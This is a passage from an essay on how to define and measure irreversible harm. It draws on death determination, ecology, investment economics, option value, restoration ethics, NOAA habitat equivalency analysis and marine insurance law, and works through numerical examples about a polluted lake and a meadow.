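Critics think that this interpretation adds a word to the law. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, which calls for a moratorium on the practice, argues from Bernat's own account of death, on which nobody can return from being dead and anyone whom doctors revive was only dying. On that account, a patient whose heart could still be restarted is not yet dead, whatever the doctors intend. Two patients whose hearts stopped five minutes ago could be in exactly the same physical condition, but if only one has refused resuscitation, the permanence standard classifies that patient as dead and the other as an emergency. Likewise, under the wide definition, one of two identical lakes can count as irreversibly harmed while the other does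 not.

New machines make it more obvious that death can depend on decisions about treatment. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* observes that in advanced health systems death after cardiac arrest can occur only once doctors stop or withhold resuscitation or a machine that oxygenates and pumps the blood. *Dilemmas concerning heart procurement in controlled donation after circulatory death* discusses a technique in which surgeons, after the declaration of death, use a pump to restore blood flow in the donor's chest and abdomen while blocking flow to the brain. Taken literally, the prediction that nobody would restart the circulation is then false. Defenders of the technique can answer that the prediction only needed to hold for blood flow to the brain.

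Bernat adds that doctors declare death in this way without any public outcry. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* asks whether the public knows that they do. The question is fair, because a family who hears "irreversible" will probably think that nothing could have restarted the heart. In 2023 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, considered a revision of the Act that would have replaced "irreversible" with "permanent". It paused the project that year because participants could not agree.

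For most purposes, Bernat's shortcut of treating permanent loss as irreversible is safer in medicine than in ecology. Without oxygen, a permanent loss of function soon becomes irreversible, so there is little time to reconsider. The decision not to restart the heart also often follows the patient's wishes. But mercury may stay in a lake for decades while budgets, technology and governments change, and the families who used to swim there may never have agreed to leave the mercury in place.

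### Two words, or a label that expires

Officials could use Bernat's distinction to address most of the concerns behind the strict view. They would keep "irreversible" for harm that no known means can undo and use a second term for harm that nobody is expected to undo. That would avoid calling the mercury simply "reversible", which would encourage the council to approve the factory. "Permanent" is probably a poor choice for the second term outside medicine, since it sounds just as final to most people. "Too costly to reverse" is better because it prompts people to ask about the cost.

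Bestelmeyer proposes a similar distinction for grazing land. Managers would use a "preventive" threshold to recognize the danger while they can still control the size of the bare patches, and a "restoration" threshold to identify what a repair has to overcome. They could then give an early warning without declaring the land lost.

The other remedy is to let the label expire. Miller and Bestelmeyer (2016) write that, because reversibility often depends on cost and public support, a novel ecosystem is "not an alternate state but a decision". Decisions can be revisited, so a council could record that dredging is too expensive at today's price and agree to review that judgment in ten years, or sooner if the price halves or someone invents a better method. Hallett and colleagues accept that new methods may change people's view of whether a threshold is reversible, so even supporters of the novel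 category have reason to agree to such reviews.

A review date is no use, however, if someone makes the repair impossible before then. Bestelmeyer warns that when ranchers and officials give up hope of restoring degraded grazing land near towns, its value for building rises relative to other uses, and they may sell it. Once the land has houses on it, nobody is likely to turn it back into grassland for a very long time. An expiring label therefore needs a rule against building on the land, or otherwise ruining its chances of recovery, before the review.

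## The case for measuring reversibility by degree

A council that knows dredging would cost $15 million and prevent $40 million of losses can decide whether to dredge without settling whether the mercury pollution is "irreversible". People who want to drop the category think the same is true of most harms. Wherever officials draw a line between reversible and irreversible harm, some nearly identical harms will fall on opposite sides of it. On this view, officials would do better to report how costly, likely or slow reversal would be.

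Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, so that what matters is "at what cost" people can reverse a harm, rather than whether they can. Precautions should then vary by degree as well. Governments should do more to prevent climate change if nobody could ever reverse it than if they could reverse it at great expense, and more in that case than if reversing it were easy. On this account, permanence matters only because it makes a harm larger. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody takes special precautions against it. Sunstein's other concern, the loss of something irreplaceable, doesn't fit on this scale.

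### Cost, probability and time

Cost is not the only thing one could measure. Charles Perrings and William Brock (2009), in *Irreversibility in Economics*, use the probability that a system will return to its earlier state within a given time. A strictly irreversible harm has a probability of zero however long anyone waits. For everything else, the answer depends on the period. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will clean the lake. The probability that it will be clean within T years is

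P(T) = 1 − 0.98ᵀ,

which is about 18 per cent for ten years, 64 per cent for fifty and 98 per cent for two hundred. Researchers who think in centuries and managers who think in decades can both accept these figures, even if they would disagree about the word.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, measure the delay before recovery instead. They treat irreversible damage as the extreme case of slow recovery, in which the delay is infinite or at least longer than anyone is planning for. Their example is a lake overloaded with nutrients from sewage. When the town diverts the sewage, the algae decline, but they remain more abundant than they were at the same nutrient level while pollution was increasing, because the algae now hold nutrients, which sink to the bottom and recycle. If the town acts early enough, the trout eventually return, perhaps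 after many years and perhaps not in their old numbers. If it acts too late, another fish takes their place and the trout may never return. Damage to one lake can therefore go from fully reversible to irreversible by small steps, with no change in the kind of pollution.

A third measure starts from a budget. The economists Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy proposed it in 1984 as a definition of flexibility, and Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, set it out as follows. Let c(x₁, x₂, z) be the cost of moving from position x₁ to position x₂ if the world turns out to be in state z. The positions that someone can reach from x₁ for no more than α are then

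G(x₁, z, α) = {x₂ : c(x₁, x₂, z) ≤ α}.

One position is more flexible than another if, for every budget and every state of the world, it gives access to everything that the other does. This test is hard to meet. A polluted lake might be cheap to make safe for swimming but impossible to make safe for fishing, while a second lake needs $15 million of work before it is safe for either. A town with $1 million can do more with the first lake, but with $20 million it may be able to do more with the second, so neither lake is more flexible overall.

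Harms can also rank differently depending on whether we measure the cost, time or likelihood of reversal. One harm may be almost certain to disappear within a century at no cost, while another may be removable next year but so expensive that probably nobody will remove it. Replacing the category "irreversible" with quantities therefore means reporting several numbers, and somebody still has to judge which of them matters for the decision at hand.

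### The loss when repair is possible

For many decisions the most useful number is the size of the loss, allowing for the possibility of repair. Suppose a harm destroys something worth V, and repair would restore a share r of that value at a reversal cost of K. If people leave the damage alone, they lose V. If they repair it, they pay K and are left with a residual loss of (1 − r)V. Assuming that they choose whichever is cheaper, the loss is

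L = min[V, (1 − r)V + K].

Repair is worthwhile as long as K is less than rV, the value it would restore. For example, if V is 100 and r is 0.8, repair leaves a residual loss of 20 and stops being worthwhile when K reaches 80.

| Reversal cost | Loss if repaired | Loss if left alone | Loss under the cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 79 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
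| 500 | 520 | 100 | 100 |
| Repair impossible | – | 100 | 100 |

The loss rises by 1 for every extra unit of reversal cost until it reaches 100 and then stays there, with no jump at 80. A definition that calls the harm irreversible once repair is no longer worthwhile puts losses of 99 and 100 in different categories, but losses of 40 and 99 in the same one. The strict definition is no better, because it separates a harm that would cost 500 to repair from one that nobody can repair, although people lose 100 either way.

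The formula leaves out what people lose while they wait for the repair. It also assumes that the people who would pay for the repair care about the whole loss, and that the loss and the repair bill can be measured on the same scale. When those assumptions fail, the formula usually understates the harm.

### Investments that firms can undo at a loss

Economists who study business investment have long treated reversibility as a matter of degree. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), Abel and Eberly consider a firm that can buy equipment at one price and sell it at a lower one. The firm can always reverse a purchase, but it loses the difference.

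Their solution has two "user costs", one for buying equipment and a lower one for selling it. A user cost is roughly what it costs to have a machine for a year. Suppose a new machine costs $100, a used one sells for $90, and interest and wear come to 15 per cent a year. If the firm could foresee demand perfectly, the user costs would be $15 and $13.50. Uncertainty widens the gap, because a firm that buys may later have to sell at a discount, and one that sells may later have to buy again at the full price. The firm buys if the extra revenue from one more machine is above the higher user cost, sells if it is below the lower one, and does nothing in between.

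The two traditional categories, reversible and irreversible, are the ends of this scale. If the firm can sell a machine for as much as it paid, the two user costs are equal and the firm adjusts its stock of machines whenever demand changes, as in the standard model of reversible investment. If a used machine is worth nothing, the firm never sells, as in the model of irreversible investment. Nobody has to choose a resale price below which investment counts as irreversible.

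However, the working-paper version of *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* reports a calculation in which, even with a small gap between the purchase and resale prices of capital, user costs are closer to those under complete irreversibility than to those under free reversal. This lends a little support to keeping the category, because when a firm can't get all its money back, treating the purchase as irreversible may predict its behaviour better than treating it as reversible.

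Baley and Blanco (2025), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, measure the gap between the purchase price of equipment and its resale price. They express it as a share of the purchase price, so 0 means no loss on resale and 1 means that used equipment has no value. They estimate the gap at 12 per cent for manufacturers in Chile. It can arise because equipment suits only one firm, because buyers suspect that used machines are of poor quality, or because of fees and obsolescence.

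This 12 per cent gap has large effects in Baley and Blanco's model. Firms buy equipment in several steps when business is good, for fear of having to sell some of it later, and sell in several steps when business is bad, so a firm that has just bought or sold is more likely to do the same again. After an economy-wide productivity shock, the adjustment that firms still have to make, added up over time, is about twice what it would be without the gap. The 12 per cent figure depends on the model as well as the data, since Baley and Blanco chose it to match both firms' investments and their response to shocks. The model may also be a poor guide to some other harms, because factories buy and sell machines repeatedly, whereas a town may have only one lake. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a harm that is 12 per cent irreversible needs only 12 per cent of the caution that a fully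 irreversible one does.

More irreversibility doesn't always mean less investment. Firms that can't sell equipment are more careful about buying it, but they also get stuck with equipment they no longer want. Abel and Eberly (1995), in *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, show that because of these opposing effects, such a firm may on average hold more or less equipment than one that can reverse its investments, even in the long run. Similarly, a country that found it very hard to remove dams might approve fewer of them and still end up with more.

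### Option value and the irreversibility effect

A firm hesitates to buy a machine partly because it may soon know more about demand. Buying gives up option value, which economists also call quasi-option value to distinguish it from what risk-averse people would pay for guaranteed access to something like a park. Sunstein gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that would cost more to extract than it is worth, to have the option of mining it if extraction becomes cheaper. Option value depends on whether a decision can be reversed and on how hard reversing it would be. Sunstein notes that people will do far more to keep their options open before marrying if law or custom makes divorce difficult.

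Fisher and Hanemann define option value exactly by comparing two planners who must decide whether to control pollution. One expects to learn more and to use that information in later decisions. The other also adjusts to new information when it arrives, but makes each decision as if no more would come. The difference between the values they place on the same first step is the value of future information. Option value is the value of that information if the planner controls pollution now, minus its value if the planner does not. When option value is positive, the second planner underrates control.

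If no later discovery could make control worthwhile once a planner has let pollution continue, later information is worthless to that planner, and option value can't be negative. Fisher and Hanemann call a period with this property "critical", and they stress that it depends on economics, not on what is technically possible. For example, a steel mill permitted on the edge of a lake could later be turned into a bowling alley that pollutes nothing. The permit is still economically irreversible if the planner is sure that the conversion would never be worthwhile. Conversely, the extinction of the lake's trout need not make the period critical if people care much more about other things that the lake provides. Whether a period is critical depends on what the planner expects at the time, even if events later prove the planner wrong.

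The *irreversibility effect* is the tendency of planners who expect to learn more to choose more flexible first steps. Narain and colleagues define it by comparing three choices. Let x* be the best first step for someone who expects to learn a lot, x** the best for someone who expects to learn less, and x̂ the step that leaves the most flexibility. The effect holds if

|x* − x̂| ≤ |x** − x̂|,

so that expecting to learn more never moves the best choice further from the flexible one. Arrow and Fisher and, separately, Henry had proved in 1974 that it holds for all-or-nothing choices such as whether to build a road through a forest.

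### A decision with two thresholds

An invented example shows how option value combines with the loss formula. A company offers a town 45 for the right to build on a meadow. The town keeps the money whatever happens later. There is a 50 per cent chance that a rare plant grows on the meadow, which would make the meadow worth 100. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Botanists will find out within a year, but if the town waits for them, the company will pay only 35. If the company builds and the meadow proves valuable, restoring it would recover 80 of the 100 at a cost of K.

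If the town waits, it will build only if the meadow proves worthless, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 35 = 17.5. Building now is worth

45 − 0.5 × min[100, 20 + K].

If repair is impossible, that comes to 45 − 50 = −5, and the town should wait. If K is 20, it comes to 45 − 20 = 25, and the town should build. The two choices tie when K is 35. (If K is below 15, the town would build even after bad news from the botanists, which makes waiting worth more than 17.5, but building at once is still better by 10.)

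| Reversal cost | Would the town repair a valuable meadow? | Building now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 25 | 17.5 | Build |
| 35 | Yes | 17.5 | 17.5 | Tie |
| 60 | Yes | 5 | 17.5 | Wait |
| 80 or more | No | −5 | 17.5 | Wait |
| Repair impossible | No | −5 | 17.5 | Wait |

The cost of repair therefore has two thresholds. Above 35, the town should wait. Above 80, the town would also leave a valuable meadow damaged, so the permission to build is irreversible in Fisher and Hanemann's economic sense. Between 35 and 80, the town would certainly repair a valuable meadow if it had built on it, but it should still wait today, just as it should if repair were impossible.

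Neither of the disputed definitions puts the line at 35. The line is at 80 if a harm counts as irreversible when nobody would pay to undo it, and there is no line at any price if the word is kept for harm that nobody can undo. If the town approves every project whose effects it calls reversible, it will build under either definition when K is 60, and lose 12.5 on average. Lowering the line to 35 would give the town the right advice before building. But after building, the town might forgo a repair that costs 60 and restores 80 because the harm is labelled irreversible, much as the old report could mislead the lakeside council. A single label can't mark both thresholds, but the town can compare an estimate of K with each of them.

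The calculation also shows that a rough estimate is good enough. Near the threshold, the two choices are almost equally good. If K is 36 and the town builds by mistake, it loses only 0.5 on average. Far from the threshold, the same mistake is more serious, with an average loss of 22 if K is 79, but only a large error in the estimate would cause it.

### When learning favours going ahead

The irreversibility effect is weaker when people can pay to reverse harm, because information is then useful after the damage as well as before it. Suppose K is 40 and the town expects to learn nothing about the meadow. Waiting is worth 0, because the town would have no reason to build later, and building now is worth −5. Repairing the meadow without knowing whether it is valuable would be no better than leaving it alone. If the botanists will report within a year, waiting is worth 17.5 and building now is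 worth 15. The report adds more to the value of building (20) than to the value of waiting (17.5), because a town that has built can skip the repair if the meadow turns out to be worthless. Waiting is still better, but its advantage falls from 5 to 2.5.

Fisher and Hanemann found the same ambiguity in a model of pollution with three periods. Under *delayed* irreversibility, a planner who does nothing now has one more chance to act before the damage becomes permanent. News that arrives in the meantime is useful even if the planner has let the pollution continue, so future learning may strengthen or weaken the case for immediate control. Under *temporary* irreversibility, pollution today does damage tomorrow that nobody can prevent, but not necessarily after that. If tomorrow's decision affects what happens later, the result is again ambiguous. If the lake recovers completely after the bad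 period, whatever the planner decides tomorrow, expecting to learn always favours control, because the planner could not use news that arrived during that period. Fisher and Hanemann suspected that information is ordinarily worth more to a planner who has controlled the pollution, but thought only case studies could settle the question.

All of these results assume that new information arrives regardless of what the planner does. The case for control is weaker if the main uncertainty is about the effects of pollution and the planner can learn about them only by polluting, and stronger if the planner can learn only by trying out controls.

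Other economists have looked for exceptions even where reversal is impossible. Larry Epstein argued in 1980 that the irreversibility effect often fails when a planner can choose any amount of investment and the current choice changes later benefits. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm must choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price leads some firms to buy less machinery and others to buy more, which looks like a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that the flexible choice differs between the firms. A small plant keeps more options open where workers can easily replace machines, because the firm can hire people if demand is high, but a large plant is more flexible where they can't. Both kinds of firm therefore move towards flexibility when they expect to learn more. This reply depends on measuring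 flexibility by the range of output a firm can produce, and somebody who measured it another way might still count the example as an exception.

Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions. In one, described by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, benefits rise, fall and then rise again as the scale of the activity increases. Narain and colleagues consider this pattern too odd to matter in practice, but it may be less odd for lakes and grasslands, which can flip from one state to another, than for factories.

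The other exception concerns a person who saves at a fixed return in one year and an uncertain return in the next, and who will learn the second return before choosing how much to save that year. Saving a lot in the first year is the flexible choice, because the money can still be spent or invested later. But if the person strongly prefers to consume about the same amount every year, expecting to learn the return reduces saving in the first year. Better information will make the later years more comfortable, so the person spends more in the first year to even out consumption. Using simulations, Narain and colleagues traced this to the preference for even consumption, not to dislike of risk. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) accept that the effect fails in such cases but hold that it applies more widely than economists had generally recognized.

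### Irreversible losses on both sides

In the examples so far, only one option, such as polluting the lake or building on the meadow, has been hard to undo. But precautions often involve sunk costs, money that nobody can recover, as with the gas-fired power stations in Saphores and Carr's example. Sunstein points out that precautions may also create new dangers. Using less fossil fuel, for example, may increase dependence on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Regulators therefore often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Even in the meadow example, the town can't recover the 10 it gives up by waiting.

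This is a serious problem for a rule requiring governments to avoid irreversible harm, because the rule may forbid both acting and not acting. It is less of a problem for someone who measures irreversibility by degree, because they can still ask how much would be lost either way and how likely each loss is. Sunstein does this for climate change and concludes that the irreversible losses from warming justify irreversible spending on cutting emissions.

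Among the economic models that Fisher reviews, Fisher and Narain's treats equipment for cutting emissions as more or less "sunk" according to how easily people can turn it into other equipment or consumption, and greenhouse gases as more or less persistent according to how fast they decay. If the risk of catastrophe doesn't depend on emissions, then the longer the gases last, the more society should invest in this equipment at first, while sunk costs have the opposite effect. To compare the two effects, a planner needs to know how sunk the equipment is and how persistent the gases are, and calling both "irreversible" leaves out that information.

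Even good measures of persistence don't settle how much persistence should matter. Charles Kolstad simulated climate policy in 1996 with a version of Nordhaus's DICE model and found that sunk costs had a significant effect on how much to invest in cutting emissions, while the irreversibility of emissions did not. In the simulation, society could make up for investing too little early by investing a bit more later. It would never have wanted to remove gases from the air faster than it emitted them, so being unable to do so made no difference. Fisher and Narain found that the persistence of the gases had a stronger effect and sunk costs a weaker one, probably because they let the risk of catastrophe rise with emissions. Fisher thinks this assumption is closer to the physical facts, but says the policy implications are quite sensitive to it.

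### When nobody knows the probabilities

Measuring by degree needs numbers that people may not have. The town can ask a contractor what it would cost to restore the meadow, but the threshold for waiting also depends on the probability that the meadow is valuable. If that probability is p, the two choices tie when

K = 15 + 10/p.

With p at 50 per cent, this gives 35, as before. If p is 90 per cent, the town should wait once the reversal cost exceeds about 26, and if p is 20 per cent, only once it exceeds 65. If p is below about 15 per cent, the town should build now even if repair is impossible. The threshold for repairing a meadow known to be valuable stays at 80 whatever p is. So a town that has no idea whether p is closer to 20 or 90 per cent still knows when it would repair the damage, but if reversal would cost between 26 and 65, it doesn't know whether to risk the damage.

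Perrings and Brock's measure has the same weakness, because it is a probability. Where experts disagree about whether a treatment would save a dying lake, as in Hansson's example, a reported 18 per cent chance of recovery may be just an average of their guesses, which looks more precise than "irreversible" but rests on no better evidence. Officials can give a range instead and check whether the decision changes within it. If the reversal cost is 70, the town should wait whether p is 20 or 90 per cent, so it doesn't need a better estimate.

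If the decision does change within the range, the town has to use a rule that works without probabilities, such as maximin or minimax regret. Even these rules use the size of the possible losses, so the town can make some use of a reversal cost when it has no idea how likely the damage is. If the reversal cost is 20, building now leaves the town with at least 5 and waiting may leave it with nothing, so maximin favours building. If repair is impossible, building could leave the town 55 worse off, so maximin favours waiting.

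## What repair does not restore

If dredging lets people swim in the lake again but not eat its fish every week, neither "reversible" nor "irreversible" describes the whole harm. The remaining proposal is to describe the parts of each harm separately instead of classifying it as a whole. Officials would state what repair can restore, what it cannot (the residual loss), and what people lose while they wait (the interim loss).

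### Losses that don't fit on a money scale

A residual loss might just be an amount, and the formula for the loss when repair is possible treats it as one, on the same scale as the repair bill. Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility concerns losses that fit badly on that scale. Sunstein argues that when people call the extinction of tigers or elephants irreversible, they mean both that the species is permanently gone and that they never valued it the way they value money. He calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that what people lose is "qualitatively distinctive" and has no real substitute. Anyone who thinks a friendship or a child is equivalent to some sum of money misunderstands what friendships and children are.

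Such things are not infinitely valuable. People spend limited amounts on seeing their friends and don't take every possible precaution to protect their children. Sunstein therefore says that no particular policy follows from the second conception. Option value at least gives regulators a reason to pay extra to keep a choice open, but a government can know that a species has a special kind of value and still not know how much to spend on saving it. Precautions may also destroy something unique, as when a dam that replaces a coal plant floods a valley. Sunstein accepts that officials can't avoid putting at least an implicit price on what they protect, and asks only that they understand what they are pricing.

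That advice is thin, but it rules out treating a payment as if it cancelled the loss. The US Supreme Court made a similar point in 1987. It refused to presume that every environmental harm is irreparable, but added that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". The Court didn't explain why, but Sunstein reads the remark as implicitly recognizing that money and nature have different kinds of value.

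### Whether a restored place is worth as much as the original

The best-known argument that some loss remains, however good the restoration, is in the philosopher Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982). In his example, a mining company wants to extract rutile, a titanium ore, from beach dunes that everyone agrees are valuable in themselves. The company promises to rebuild and replant the dunes, and says the loss is therefore only temporary. Elliot calls the idea behind this promise the "restoration thesis", which holds that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying the original.

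Real restorations usually fall short, but Elliot supposes that this one is perfect and that even close inspection would not reveal the mining.

1. People have good reason to value some things partly for how they came to exist.
2. Natural areas are among those things, because part of their value is that people did not make them and that their history is unbroken.
3. A restored area has a different history, however closely it resembles the original.
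4. So a restored area lacks part of the value that the original had.

Elliot supports the first step with examples from art. If a council needs to lay a sewer under a fragile sculpture and offers the owner an exact copy, the owner is unlikely to accept it as full compensation. Someone who swaps a real Vermeer for a perfect replica has taken something from its owner, even if the owner never finds out and enjoys the replica just as much.

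For the second step, Elliot describes having long admired a stand of tall, straight, evenly spaced mountain ash, then valuing it less after learning that people had planted it to replace a burnt forest. This step is the easiest to dispute. Much of what people admire in a painting is what its author intended and achieved, and Elliot admits that nature has no author. The argument relies on the claim that knowing where a forest came from rightly changes how people judge it. Someone who only wants trees, birds and shade can reject that claim without contradicting themselves.

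Philosophers call that person's view an "end-state" view and Elliot's a "historical" one. Scoville (2013) argues in *Historical environmental values* that defenders of historical views still need to specify which part of a place's history matters. The choice between the views also affects which moral theories can explain the loss. Martin (1979) argues in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable* that utilitarianism can account for most persuasive appeals to irreplaceability but can't justify preserving something for its history or origin.

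Elliot concludes that restored dunes are still worth having, and that the value they lack is one consideration among many, so the mine may be justified anyway. Elliot even advises environmentalists to argue mainly that restoration will not work in practice, because that objection appeals to people whatever their values.

The philosopher Andrew Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, replies that much ecological restoration is more like repairing a painting than forging one. The comparison with forgery fits what Light calls malicious restoration, where a promise of repair serves as an excuse for doing the damage, but it fits poorly when people are trying to mend damage already done. Suppose a road accident damages the middle panel of a three-panel painting and a conservator repairs it. The painting has lost little, if anything, because people value the work as a whole.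 Similarly, a restored strip of forest that lets animals move between two wild areas may share in the value of the whole landscape.

How much of the original value a repair restores also depends on the method. Light borrows the philosopher Mark Sagoff's distinction between repairs that clean a work or reattach its own pieces and repairs that add new material. In 1972 a man with a hammer broke the Madonna's arm and nose in Michelangelo's *Pietà*. Restorers at the Vatican reattached the fragments they had and rebuilt the rest from a plaster cast. Light agrees with Sagoff that the result is no longer simply a Michelangelo, and concedes that ecological restorations that add new material can't have the full value of the original. But Light compares clean-ups to cleaning a painting. Removing the mercury from a lake and leaving the mud in place would be this kind of repair, while replacing the lake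 bed would be closer to rebuilding the missing parts of the *Pietà*.

Elliot and Light disagree less than they seem to. A council deciding whether to allow a mine in return for a promise of restoration faces the case that Light calls malicious, so Elliot's objection still applies there. Elliot gives no reason to leave a place unrepaired once it has been damaged, and Light gives good reasons to think that the loss remaining after repair may be small.

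### Replacing a function and restoring the thing

More than a century ago, the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned the felling of some poplars beside the Thames near Oxford. Westeren (2025) points out in *Preserving value in the face of climate change* that people have replanted the poplars twice, and that poplars stand there again today. The new trees give a passing walker the same shade and reflections in the water, but they are not the trees that Hopkins knew. Whether anything remains lost depends on what people valued about the old ones.

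Matthes (2013) proposes in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* that a thing is irreplaceable in a meaningful sense only if every plausible substitute would fail to be valuable *in the same way*. Someone who loses an umbrella wants another umbrella and has no reason to mourn the first. Even things valued for their history can have substitutes. If a family treasures several heirlooms just because they belonged to a great-grandmother, each is valuable in the same way as the others, though losing one would still be sad.

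Whether a thing can be replaced depends on what people value it for. A reservoir could replace a lake as a source of drinking water, but not for a woman who swims there because her father taught her to swim there, or for a biologist who studies a fish that lives nowhere else. Replacing one function therefore makes up for only part of the loss. To describe the rest, officials first need a list of what people valued about the lake, including things with no obvious use.

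Matthes also distinguishes irreplaceability from incommensurability, whereas Sunstein uses "incommensurable" for things that lack substitutes. Things valuable in very different ways may still be comparable on one scale, and the owner of an irreplaceable painting may have good reason to sell it. So the loss of something irreplaceable can still be larger or smaller than another loss.

### Charging for the wait

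Interim loss is often easier to measure, and US law makes polluters pay for it. When a spill damages natural resources that belong to the public, officials act as trustees and claim damages. According to *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995), a guide from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, they can claim the cost of restoring the resources, compensation for the interim loss, and the reasonable costs of assessing the damage. Trustees spend the compensation on replacing what was lost, for example by creating extra marsh near the damaged one, or let the polluter do the work. People who missed out on fishing don't receive any of it as cash.

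The guide explains how to decide how much extra habitat the polluter owes. According to *Habitat and Resource Equivalency Analysis 30 Years*, US assessments nearly always use this method or a close relative of it. The unit is the service-acre-year, which is what one healthy acre provides in a year. "Services" include whatever a habitat does for people or for the rest of nature, such as sheltering young fish or filtering water. If a spill damages J acres, the polluter owes P acres of replacement habitat, where

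P = J × (Σ dₜlₜ) / (Σ dₜgₜ).

Here lₜ is the average share of normal services that a damaged acre loses in year t, and gₜ is the average share that a replacement acre gains. The factor dₜ = 1/1.03ᵗ gives each year about 3 per cent less weight than the year before, on the assumption that people would rather have habitat sooner.

In NOAA's invented example, a tanker spills oil over 20 acres of marsh in 2000. Grass shrimp, which the example uses as an indicator of the marsh's health, fall to half their normal density. The calculation goes like this:

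- In 2000 the marsh loses 20 × 0.5 = 10 service-acre-years. In 2001 it loses another 10, which count as 9.7 after discounting.
- After replanting, the marsh recovers steadily from 2002 and is back to normal by the end of 2009. The total discounted loss is 55.1.
- A poor marsh nearby provides 25 per cent of normal services. Restoration raises this to 100 per cent between 2002 and 2011, and it stays there forever. Each acre gains 21.0 service-acre-years in total.
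- The polluter therefore owes 55.1 / 21.0 = 2.62 acres.

The answer is so much smaller than 20 acres mainly because the damage lasts ten years and the improvement lasts forever, so most of the compensation comes late. By the end of 2009, when the oiled marsh has recovered, the replacement has provided only about 9 per cent of its total discounted benefit. Someone who fished there all their life and died in 2008 would have received very little of it. NOAA tells trustees to consider who loses and who gains, but the formula adds up acres regardless of who benefits from them.

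If the marsh never fully recovers, NOAA's method counts the losses forever. The table varies how far the marsh recovers and keeps the example's other figures.

| Recovery of the oiled marsh | Discounted loss (service-acre-years) | Replacement owed (acres) |
|---|---|---|
| To 100% by the end of 2009 | 55.1 | 2.62 |
| To 90% by the end of 2009, then no further | 112.8 | 5.37 |
| None: it stays at 50% forever | 343.3 | 16.3 |

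A permanent shortfall of 10 per cent doubles what the polluter owes. The method treats this loss as an interim loss that never ends, so the polluter can make up for it with more marsh. That is reasonable only if the new marsh provides services of the same type and quality, and of comparable value. NOAA adds that the changes in services must be too small to affect what each unit is worth. For example, an extra pound of salmon is worth more when the harvest has failed than when salmon are plentiful. If the spill had wiped out a species found only in that marsh, no number of acres elsewhere would meet these conditions. The result also depends on the choice of indicator. If the shrimp return and the herons don't, a calculation based on shrimp will show a full recovery.

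### Which losses to count

The old report that called the mercury damage irreversible would have been more useful to the lakeside councillor if it had described the parts of the harm separately. The town cannot recover the $10 million lost before anyone could dredge, but it loses the other $40 million only if it doesn't dredge. With both figures, the report would have been a warning before the factory opened and a reason to dredge ten years later.

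Measuring what is still missing after a repair requires a baseline. eCFR's *Definitions*, part of the online text of US federal regulations, defines the baseline for oil spills as the condition "that would have existed had the incident not occurred". This may differ from the condition before the spill. Suppose a lake had 1,000 trout before a spill, disease would have reduced them to 600 anyway, and the clean-up brings them back to 600. Compared with the lake before the spill, the residual loss is 400 trout, but under the regulations it is zero. The legal baseline is fairer to the polluter, who didn't cause the disease. It is also harder to establish, because trustees can't observe the lake as it would have been and have to estimate its condition, for instance from historical records or data on comparable places.

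On a strict view of uniqueness, a thing's particular history is enough to make it irreplaceable. Everything has such a history, so everything would be irreplaceable, which Matthes calls the "proliferation problem". Every harm would then have an irreversible part, and pointing this out would not help officials decide which harms to worry about.

The usual reply is that the residual loss must also be serious. Sunstein compares this to the rule for preliminary injunctions, court orders that stop an activity until the court decides the case. A plaintiff has to show that the harm would be both irreparable and serious. The loss of a very small forest with no wildlife hardly justifies special precautions, even if nobody can reverse it. Matthes's test rules out many other cases, since most things with a unique history have substitutes that are valuable in the same way. Officials could first ask whether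 anything else would be valuable in the same way and, if not, how much the loss matters.

"Serious" is about as vague as "too expensive", so people will still argue over thresholds, but at least they will be arguing about what repair would leave missing rather than about the whole harm. A ministry may see a forest as trivial even though a village buries its dead there. Pols and Romijn would judge the loss by what the villagers have reason to value.

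Officials also can't always judge the interim loss and the residual loss separately, because a long wait can add to what repair fails to restore. Suppose families stop fishing in the lake for forty years while they wait for dredging. The fish may then be safe to eat, but the people who knew where and when to catch them may have died without teaching anyone. Dredging thirty years earlier might have saved that knowledge.

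## How much cost is too much, and for whom

Dredging a lake for $15 million is cheap compared with $40 million in future losses, but far beyond the savings of a fishing village, and it may be a routine expense for a large mining company. Anyone who calls a harm "too costly to reverse" therefore has to say what they are comparing the cost with. Laws and ethical theories use different standards, so the same harm can count as reversible under one and irreversible under another.

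### When repair costs more than the thing is worth

The simplest standard comes from marine insurance. Under section 60 of the UK's *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, a damaged ship is a "constructive total loss" if repairing it would cost more than it would be worth once repaired. A captured ship can also qualify if recovering it would cost more than its value or if the owner is unlikely to get it back. The Act has a separate term, "actual total loss", for property that is destroyed, too badly damaged to count as the same kind of thing, or impossible to recover.

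Marine insurers already have the two terms that supporters of the strict view would like officials to use. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Marine insurance*, the rest of insurance law recognises only repairable and irreparable damage.

In the meadow example, the marine standard gives the upper threshold of 80, beyond which repair isn't worthwhile, but it doesn't help set the lower threshold of 35.

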